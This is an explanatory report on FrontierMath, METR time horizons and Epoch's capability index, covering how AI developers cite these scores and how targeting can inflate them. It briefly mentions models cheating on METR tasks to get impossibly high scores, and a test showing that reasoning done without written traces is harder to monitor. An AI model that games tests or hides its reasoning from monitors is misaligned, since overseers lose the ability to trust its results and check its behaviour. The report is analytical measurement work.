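# FrontierMath, METR time horizons and AI developers' launch claims

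## The three measures and what forecasters do with them

FrontierMath, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the task time horizon are three measures of what AI models can do. Researchers outside the AI companies built them to track and forecast AI progress, and the companies now quote them when they release models. In 2026, for instance, the AI company Anthropic said in the system card for one of its Haiku models (the document that reports a new model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) that its progress was about 1.7 times as fast as before, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This raises the questions of whether forecasters can still rely on such figures once the companies have a reason to raise them, and whether the people who build the measures can still be seen as neutral.

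Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on trends in AI, makes FrontierMath and the ECI. The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do on their own and what dangers might follow.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of 338 mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. They cover most major branches of mathematics, from computation-heavy number theory to abstract category theory. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 hold 295 problems, ranging from undergraduate material to exploratory work for an advanced graduate student, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Tier 4 holds the other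 43, which are at the level of research mathematics. Epoch has published twelve problems and keeps the rest private, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, can see some of them.

Every FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The function has 30 seconds to run. A right answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns nothing. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), it must submit whatever it has. Automatic checking makes the test easy to repeat and avoids disputes about grading, but a model that finds the right answer by numerical search and a good guess scores as well as one that could prove it.

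In May 2026 Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. On 12 June it released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the old set. Scores from the spring and autumn of 2026 therefore come from different versions of the test. Epoch also maintains a separate collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, whose solutions a computer can likewise verify (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*). This collection matters more now that the best models have solved nearly all of Tier 4.

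### The time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, because models soon climb from near zero to the maximum score. Someone then has to write a harder test and guess how the two compare. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein says the aim was a single vertical axis that could serve for many years. For that axis, METR uses human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

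Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the time-horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They began with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

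METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of one times four), whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. Rein says METR uses the geometric mean because some people take many times longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. METR leaves out failed attempts, and on the longer tasks 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Rein grants that a skilled person's failure is a sign of difficulty, but says METR would need many more attempts to make good use of it.

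METR then has the AI attempt the same tasks. It connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and returns their results, and chooses the scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks. It runs this agent about six times on each task in the main set and checks the runs for cases where the agent got points without doing the work.

Agents mostly succeed on short tasks and mostly fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results. Write *t* for the human time of a task, *h* for the model's 50% horizon and *β* for the steepness of the curve:

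P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of *t*. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*, which is the point METR uses as the 50% horizon. A model with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that in practice the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a slightly flatter curve, with *β* near 0.86.

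A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI takes, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it finishes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

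A model's time horizon also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Early in 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured some older models again. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the old models' horizons were now lower and the new ones' higher, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR also disclosed that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other lengths were estimates. Horizons that long are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours, as 5 to 66 hours. METR later labeled all horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

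On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

Forecasters often plot the horizon on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space, but the doublings are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that they are. He found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while outside that range difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours,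 though both are tenfold increases. Forecasts that extend METR's line into the future are thus based partly on a range where longer tasks were barely harder.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To produce the ECI, Epoch collects results from many existing benchmarks and combines them into a single estimate of each model's general ability. It likens this number to an IQ score.

No model has taken every test, which makes models hard to compare. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 20% on a hard one, while model C has only a result on the hard one, 50%. Because A took both, its results put the two benchmarks on a common scale, and C lands well above A. Model B, with only a 95% on the easy benchmark, lands a little above A, but with less certainty, because a test separates models poorly when their scores are near the maximum. Epoch fits all models and benchmarks at once. It assigns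 each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and adjusts these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

The ECI's curves have the same S shape as METR's, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people need to complete it, while Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it. An ECI score therefore has no human unit. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. At the index's launch, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the METR horizon, which forecasters can use to estimate a horizon where METR has no measurement.

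Epoch fits all the scores jointly, so a new result for one model can change the scores of others. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. Some results come from Epoch's own runs or independent leaderboards, but others come from developers' reports. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which adds its own unpublished benchmarks.

### Two uses in forecasting

Some forecasters want to predict the score itself. On the day Epoch announced Tier 4, a question opened on the prediction market Manifold about the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of 2025. The best model then scored 6.25%. At one point, traders gave a 61% chance to a final score between 10 and 20%, and 22% to one between 20 and 30%. The question resolves on the results that Epoch lists, so any points a company gained by training on lookalike problems would have counted, and a good forecaster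 would have allowed for them. A change to the test, like the corrections of June 2026, is a bigger threat to this sort of question than anything a developer does in training.

Forecasts matter far more when they use the score to predict something else, such as the date when AI systems can do AI research without people. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains a model of this kind. It has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes this judgment in *Against the METR graph* and disputes it. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the group's model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

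In November 2026 the group shortened its timelines after a METR team spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz discusses the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, as now expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The METR team concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the gain. The estimate of the speedup rests largely on the ECI. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check how the team reasoned from the speedup to AI's part in it.

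Targeting, meaning any deliberate effort by a developer to raise a score, can make such a forecast too early. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of that. Those doublings would take about 27 months at the paper's rate of one every seven months, or about 15 months at the four-month rate that Newsroom America gives. If a quarter of the recent growth came from training aimed at tasks like METR's and carried over to nothing else, the real doubling time would be a little over five months, and the wait would be 20 months instead of 15. A one-off boost would distort the forecast less. If targeting doubled the horizon once and then stopped, the forecast date would be too early by one doubling time, and the error would not grow after that.

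So a forecaster of this second sort needs the score to stay connected to real work. Companies have begun to publish some figures on the work itself. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

### Goodhart's law and four ways to raise a score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this optimization pressure as one of three reasons AI benchmarks become less useful. The others are saturation, when the best models score so high that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, when test problems or their solutions get into a model's training data. The report reviews other people's work and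 offers no new evidence. Language models drafted it, and researchers at the think tank RAND checked it.

Developers can target a score in four ways.

1. Training on the test items. The model sees the actual problems or solutions in training, and may then recall answers it could not have worked out. (This can also happen by accident.) METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason, and Epoch holds some of FrontierMath's solutions back from OpenAI.

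2. Training on similar tasks. A company can buy or generate practice material that resembles the test. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of METR's mid-length tasks were machine-learning jobs and security puzzles, which companies can order from data vendors. Only 14 tasks lay in the range that mattered at the time, so one or two more successes would lift the horizon noticeably. The post does not accuse anyone of chasing the chart. Its complaint is that METR measures exactly what the companies were already working on, and Rein, for his part, calls the worry about this overlap legitimate.

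3. Choosing models or settings by the score. A developer can train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on the test, or try several scaffolds, budgets and numbers of attempts and report the best result. Settings matter even when nobody is trying to win. When METR moved to new evaluation software, OpenAI's o3 scored 78 minutes on the same tasks where it had scored 94. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems, 13% of the tier as it then stood, but not the same six. Anyone who counted a problem as solved if either run got it would report 17%.

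4. Choosing which scores to publish. A developer can run twenty benchmarks and announce the eight that flatter the model. Epoch AI concedes that developers' reports may be cherry-picked, and adds results from its own tests and from leaderboards that report whatever the outcome. METR's rule is to publish once a model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind, though it lacks the staff to test everything: after the update of 8 May 2026 its page listed three recent models with no horizon yet, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

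If Epoch or METR runs the released model itself, under settings it chose beforehand, selective publication and flattering settings lose most of their effect, although the developer may still have picked that version of the model for its score. Memorised answers still raise the score in a rerun, but they can be detected when the model does worse on problems its developer never saw. Practice on similar tasks is harder to detect because it raises the score on unseen problems too. It may also have taught the model something useful, in which case the higher score partly reflects real ability.

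## How the scores entered launch announcements and system cards

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, the month after Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath. The company said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, and a bar chart in its marketing material compared this with the previous best result of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Nobody outside OpenAI had checked the figure. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed it but wrote that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". When Epoch later tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, the score was much lower.

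Since then, developers have quoted Epoch's and METR's measures for three purposes: to advertise a model, to report what an outside evaluator found, and to decide whether a model has crossed one of the developer's own safety thresholds. Advertisements mostly quote FrontierMath, METR's time horizon appears among the outside findings in system cards, and companies use their own versions of the ECI in threshold decisions. The purpose matters to anyone worried about inflated scores, because a company gains from a high score in an advertisement, but a high score in a threshold assessment may oblige it to add costly safeguards.

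### Advertising a model

OpenAI has access to many of the FrontierMath problems, so it can test its own models before a launch and announce a score the same day. Anthropic and Google lack that access, so a FrontierMath score for Claude or Gemini normally has to come from Epoch. No company can produce a METR time horizon or an ECI score alone, because METR keeps most of its tasks private and runs the agents itself, and Epoch computes the ECI.

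This probably explains a gap in the figures from December 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their newest models on six benchmarks. FrontierMath was the only benchmark with scores from just one company. OpenAI reported 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the comparison had no FrontierMath scores for Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's two Gemini 3 models.

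GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a web digest of AI news by Agentic Phenomenology, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 35.4%. This figure is second-hand and predates the June 2026 corrections, so part of the difference between it and the autumn scores comes from changes to the test.

FrontierMath was most prominent in September 2026, when OpenAI wrote in the first lines of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The table further down gives 97.6%, or about one missed problem. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, at 83.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, and has no figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI tested its own models and, for every benchmark, reports the best result at any effort setting (how much reasoning the model does before it answers), which is a mild form of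 choosing settings by the score. The post also quotes Greg Burnham of Epoch: "The story is: end of one era, start of another."

OpenAI included unflattering results in its score tables, where a Claude model beats Astra in five of 40 rows. The text is more selective, putting OpenAI's strongest numbers first and drawing broad conclusions. It calls Astra "the best model for software engineering to date", although a Claude model leads in three of the six coding rows. Astra also trails in software engineering on Epoch's index, the ECI. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee, gives it an overall ECI of 166, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but has 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. Epoch says the best models improve by 14 points a year, so an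 overall lead of two points is worth about seven weeks of progress. A reader who saw only the two FrontierMath scores, 97.6% and 87.8%, would probably have guessed a larger gap.

Once a model has scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the next one can gain at most 2.4 points, so that tier loses most of its value as an advertisement. OpenAI's November 2026 launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, leads with professional work and lower costs.

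### Reporting an outside evaluator's findings

METR's tests have appeared in OpenAI's system cards since at least GPT-4.5, in February 2025. OpenAI gave METR access to an earlier checkpoint of the model (a saved version that the public never used) a week before the release, and described the tests in the system card. That left METR little time, as it says a time-horizon measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks breaks and someone has to repair it. METR had not yet published its time-horizon method, which came out three weeks after the release, on 19 March.

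METR's time-horizon method was already public when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. METR published its evaluation of both models that day, which it called preliminary, and OpenAI included METR's findings in the system card. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August.

In this setting a long horizon is a warning, since a model that can finish long tasks alone can also do more damage alone. METR says it tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess such risks. An outside evaluator may also publish findings that a company would be unlikely to advertise. In June 2025, for example, METR reported that recent models had tried to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores.

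The term "time horizon" has since spread to other evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One measures the length of competition mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing out any reasoning. Astra's horizon on this test was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The result matters for safety because developers check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning is harder to monitor. The institute cautioned that contamination may have inflated the figure and that it had little time for testing.

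OpenAI published the launch post and the system card on the same day. In the post, it acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor but did not give the institute's number. The post's 40 rows of scores did not include a METR horizon.

### Deciding whether a model crosses a safety threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains the company's own rules on which safeguards a model needs. One danger it covers is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. To look for signs of this, Anthropic adapted the ECI into the AECI, which it introduced in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes the method.

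To calculate AECI scores, Anthropic combines Epoch's public results with its own, which together cover about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fits all the scores together, as Epoch does for the ECI. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

The next step is to plot the scores of Anthropic's best models over time. If progress is steady, they lie along a straight line. To test for acceleration, Anthropic picks one past model as a breakpoint, fits one line to the period before it and another to the period after it, and compares their slopes:

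slope ratio = (points per year after the break) / (points per year before the break)

A ratio of 1 means that scores are rising at the same rate as before, and a ratio of 2 means that they are rising twice as fast. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
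| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the break nearly agree, but the slopes after it do not, mainly because the later period is so short. If a new model scores 6 points above the old trend line, it adds roughly 36 points a year to the later slope when the breakpoint is two months back, but only 12 when it is six months back. Opus 4.6 came out shortly before Mythos Preview, so placing the break there produces an estimated fourfold acceleration from one strong model. The ratios near 2 are more believable, though they also depend on very few models.

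Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, compares both models with a line fitted to Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6, eight in all. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lies about 5.8 points above it. Opus 4.7 lies about 1.0 point above it, which is within the error bars. At that rate, Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 less than one month ahead.

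If Mythos Preview had already made Anthropic's research much faster, the next model would probably also have landed well above the trend line. Opus 4.7 did not, which is some evidence against a large and immediate effect. The evidence is weak because research that sped up in the spring might not show in a model until months later. Anthropic's slope ratio leaves out Opus 4.7, since it is calculated only from models that set a new record and Mythos Preview scores higher. A model that falls back to the old trend can therefore lower the ratio only if it is also the company's best so far.

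The baseline also changes between reports. For the period up to Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a slope of 15.7 points a year in the Mythos Preview assessment but 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card, and a lower slope makes every later model look further ahead. The difference may arise because new results can shift old scores, as with the ECI.

Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. A different, equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker. Since the line includes only one company's models, it may bend for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index and has now caught up. He sees at least some chance that the bend reflects this catching up, helped by more resources and a shift in focus.

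Even an undisputed bend in the trend would not show that a threshold had been crossed. The slope reflects the work that went into building a model, not what that model will contribute to the next one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward and attributed the change to advances by human researchers. A bend in the AECI could be a reason to ask whether a threshold had been crossed, but Anthropic needed other evidence to answer that question. The factor of 1.7 that Anthropic gave in a system card for one of its Haiku models appears to be a ratio of the same kind, and it has the same limits.

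OpenAI now also has an internal version of the ECI, called the OECI. The company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, set a High and a Critical level for several kinds of dangerous ability, including AI self-improvement. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High for self-improvement. In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, the first time it had given a publicly released model that rating for self-improvement. It rated GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model released at the same time, below High.

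Mowshowitz lists five tests behind these judgments. The models had to:

- find out why research experiments at OpenAI had failed
- write fast programs for an OpenAI chip
- cut the time needed to train a small language model
- improve an already trained model within a fixed budget
- compete on machine-learning problems

He also notes that the OECI has few data points and that Astra and Sol are very close on it. OpenAI put the two models on different sides of the High threshold, so the OECI can hardly have decided their classification. The task tests, several of which clearly separated the models, must have counted for more.

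The OECI appears again in OpenAI's report on research acceleration, also from November 2026. The company has progressed by 16.4 points a year on this index since August 2025, against the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The first figure is 17% higher, but this is not a slope ratio in Anthropic's sense, because the two figures come from different indices and cover different periods. The choice of benchmarks alone could produce a gap of that size. OpenAI argues in the report that AI companies should have to publish indicators of this kind.

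### The dated record

The table lists the claims in order of date. "Trend" means the line through Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

| Date | Model | Measure | Figure | Who ran the test | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Dec 2024 | o3 | FrontierMath | 25.2% | OpenAI | Launch announcement |
| 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5, early checkpoint | METR's pre-release tests | Several results | METR | System card |
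| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | 50% time horizon | About 1.5 hours | METR | System card, METR's site |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 50% time horizon | 2 h 17 min | METR | System card, METR's site |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 40.3% | OpenAI | Launch claim |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | AECI | 5.8 points above trend; slope ratio 1.86 to 4.28 | Anthropic | Safety assessment in system card |
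| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | AECI | 1.0 point above trend | Anthropic | Safety assessment in system card |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | FrontierMath Tier 4, first version | 35.4% | Unclear | Second-hand report |
| 2026 | A Claude Haiku model | Speed of progress | 1.7 times the earlier rate | Anthropic | System card |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierMath Tier 4, second version | 97.6% | OpenAI | Launch post |
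| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mathematics horizon without written reasoning | 30.9 min | UK AI Security Institute | System card |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OECI | Close to GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Safety assessment in system card |
| Nov 2026 | OpenAI's best models | OECI | 16.4 points a year | OpenAI | Research report |

All the models in the table come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence for Google is thin. Buntz's comparison and OpenAI's table of September 2026 gave no FrontierMath figure for Google's models, but a competitor's table may leave out a score that Google has published. By May 2026 METR had published horizons for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, and for several Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but this doesn't show that the developers quoted them. METR's list of updates up to that date includes no model from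 Meta.

### Did OpenAI and Anthropic compete over time horizons?

In April 2026 the New York Times reported that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", in an article reprinted by The Indian Express. The sentence includes no example. If it means that the companies advertised their horizons against each other, the table does not support it. No METR figure in the table comes from a launch post, and those OpenAI quoted were in system cards, among the safety findings.

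Developers would have had difficulty competing on METR time horizons at launch, because the scores could arrive weeks later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR published the model's time horizon 25 days later, on 19 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and METR published that model's time horizon 55 days later, on 4 February. Developers also cannot count on getting a time horizon, since METR does not test every model. OpenAI has neither problem with FrontierMath, which may be why its launch claims rely on that benchmark.

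The Times's claim is better supported if it means that the companies' models kept overtaking each other. Over the winter of 2025–26, the top place on METR's chart passed from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.2 and then to Opus 4.6. Staff at either company may also have celebrated these results on social media or in talks with investors, which would not appear in launch posts and system cards. But overtaking does not show that anyone was trying to top the chart. Both companies sell agents that write software, and customers pay more for agents that can handle longer jobs, so horizons would have risen in turn at both companies even if neither had looked at METR's results.

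The article also says that companies have put hundreds of billions of dollars into data centers and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". More computing power probably lengthens time horizons, but the companies had ample commercial reasons to buy it. The chart may have helped persuade investors, though that would make it an argument for the spending rather than its goal.

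## The view that targeting spoils the measures

Critics of the time horizon argue that a company can distort METR's chart without looking at it. If developers train their models on the kinds of tasks METR uses, the horizon rises faster than the models' ability to do other work. A developer can distort FrontierMath or the ECI in the same way.

### Fourteen tasks

The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* makes this case in the most detail. Its author, shash42, published it on 20 December 2025, the day after METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. For most of that year the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours, and METR's suite had only 14 tasks of that length. The post claims that these tasks "ruled AI discourse in 2025".

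METR keeps most of its tasks private, but their subjects are public. Most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours long come from a collection called HCAST. An appendix to the HCAST paper describes each task in order of length, so readers can see which machine-learning jobs and security puzzles fall in the critical range. The puzzles are "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. shash42 points out that OpenAI openly trains its Codex coding models in these skills, presumably for its own reasons, and that a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could overtake its rivals on the chart by doing the same.

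The mix of tasks can strongly affect a model's time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 60% of the tasks one to two hours long, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks two to four hours long. Most of those six were security contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic had held back on training hacking skills for safety reasons. If so, a decision unrelated to METR lowered the horizon.

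METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much a few extra successes are worth. If the steepness *β* stays fixed, the fit chooses the horizon *h* at which the curve predicts as many successes as the model actually had. One more success pushes *h* up until the curve predicts one more. How far it moves depends on how close together the tasks are. Fourteen tasks between one and four hours are spread over two doublings, which makes seven per doubling, so for *k* extra successes:

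new horizon = *h* × 2^(*k*/7)

Solving one more task would raise a model's horizon from two hours to 2 hours 12 minutes, and solving two more would raise it to 2 hours 26 minutes. Solving seven more would double it. If horizons double every seven months, each extra task solved equals one month of progress. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved three of the six tasks it failed, its horizon would have been about 79 minutes instead of 59.

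*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that horizons double with roughly every 6 percentage points of total score. On a suite of 170 tasks that is about ten tasks, so one more success would raise the horizon by about 7%, compared with 10% in the calculation above. Either gain could change which company's model leads the chart, but it should matter little to a forecaster, since the error bars on a single horizon have usually been a factor of two in each direction.

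A developer who wanted to raise its model's horizon would also have to pick the right tasks, because practice on short ones could lower it. METR fits a separate steepness to each model's curve. Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. According to the forum post, editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it solves every short task it had failed lowers its horizon by about a quarter, from 12 hours to 9.

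The best reply to shash42 is that 14 tasks affect only the latest points on a chart that covers several years. In a note for METR (2026), a main author on the time-horizon paper agrees that the suite has too few tasks over two hours, but says the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's figure. When METR (2026) recalculated that trend with the enlarged suite, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days. This is some evidence that the trend does not depend on a few odd tasks, but it is limited because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models and had planned to take many of the new tasks from the same HCAST collection. METR also called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in February 2026, so a handful of tasks again decides the results for models near the top of the suite.

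### Real capability plus error

The dispute over the 14 tasks is one case of a general problem, which a simple equation describes:

score = real capability + error

The error is everything that changes a score without changing the ability that forecasters care about, including luck, memorized answers and practice that helps only on the test. Goodhart's law is then a claim about what happens to the error when someone tries hard to raise the score.

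Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarize recent mathematical work on this question in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Their subject is how AI companies train their systems, where a formula stands in for what the developer wants, but the reasoning also applies to a benchmark that stands in for real ability. They consider selecting only the candidates with the highest scores, then raising the cutoff further and further. The effect on real ability depends on whether ability or error varies more at the extremes.

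Suppose a company trains 1,000 versions of a model. Their real abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ten of the versions have seen some of the test's answers, which raises their scores by 20 to 80 points without improving their ability. The company keeps the versions with the highest scores.

| Versions kept | Average real ability, compared with a typical version |
|---|---|
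| Top 500 | 1.6 points higher |
| Top 100 | 3.2 points higher |
| Top 20 | 2.6 points higher |
| Top 10 | No higher |

Stricter selection helps at first. The top 100 versions are better than the top 500, because most of them scored well through ability. As selection gets stricter still, the ten versions that saw the answers make up more of the group, until they fill the top 10. The average score rises at every step, so a company that looked only at scores would see steady improvement.

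Without those ten versions, stricter selection would have kept helping. Maier and colleagues call a case benign when the extreme values come mostly from real ability. In the weak case, extreme errors are common enough that further selection eventually achieves nothing. In the strong case, further selection does harm, as it does here between the top 100 and the top 10. They argue that nobody can know in advance where the harm begins, because that would require a formula for the real goal, and developers who had one would use it instead of a stand-in.

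This argument shows that high scores can stop tracking ability, but not that they have. The mathematicians proved their results only for particular kinds of distributions. A company that chooses the best of five nearly finished versions is also far from the strict end of the table. If one version in 100 has seen the answers, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five has. But training on thousands of tasks resembling the test is a much stronger form of selection, because it adjusts the model step by step toward whatever earns points.

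### Inflated levels and inflated slopes

For forecasters, whether the error grows matters more than how large it is. The error multiplies the measured time horizon, so an error that doubles it and then stays constant makes forecasts early by only one doubling time.

Inflation that grows over time also changes the slope. If the true horizon doubles twice a year and the inflation doubles once a year, the measured horizon doubles three times a year, or every four months.

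| Time | True horizon | Inflation | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | 1× | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 4 hours | 2× | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 16 hours | 4× | 64 hours |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 8× | 512 hours |

Here the forecasting error is larger for more distant milestones. The measured horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) after about 30 months, but the true horizon takes 44. The measured horizon reaches one working year (2,000 hours) after 44 months, and the true horizon after 66. The error would not be visible on the chart, because three real doublings a year would produce the same line.

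If the inflation started partway through, the line would bend upward, and a forecaster could mistake the bend for accelerating progress. Some forecasts are very sensitive to such bends. The AI Futures Project's model includes an assumption about how much easier each doubling is than the last. According to METR's note, changing this assumption alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

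Inflation might keep growing because developers keep buying more training tasks. They now train models on large numbers of tasks that a computer can grade, and METR needs tasks of this kind too. The METR author acknowledges that METR's tasks will overestimate real-world performance unless they are more realistic than the developers' own, "which is hard".

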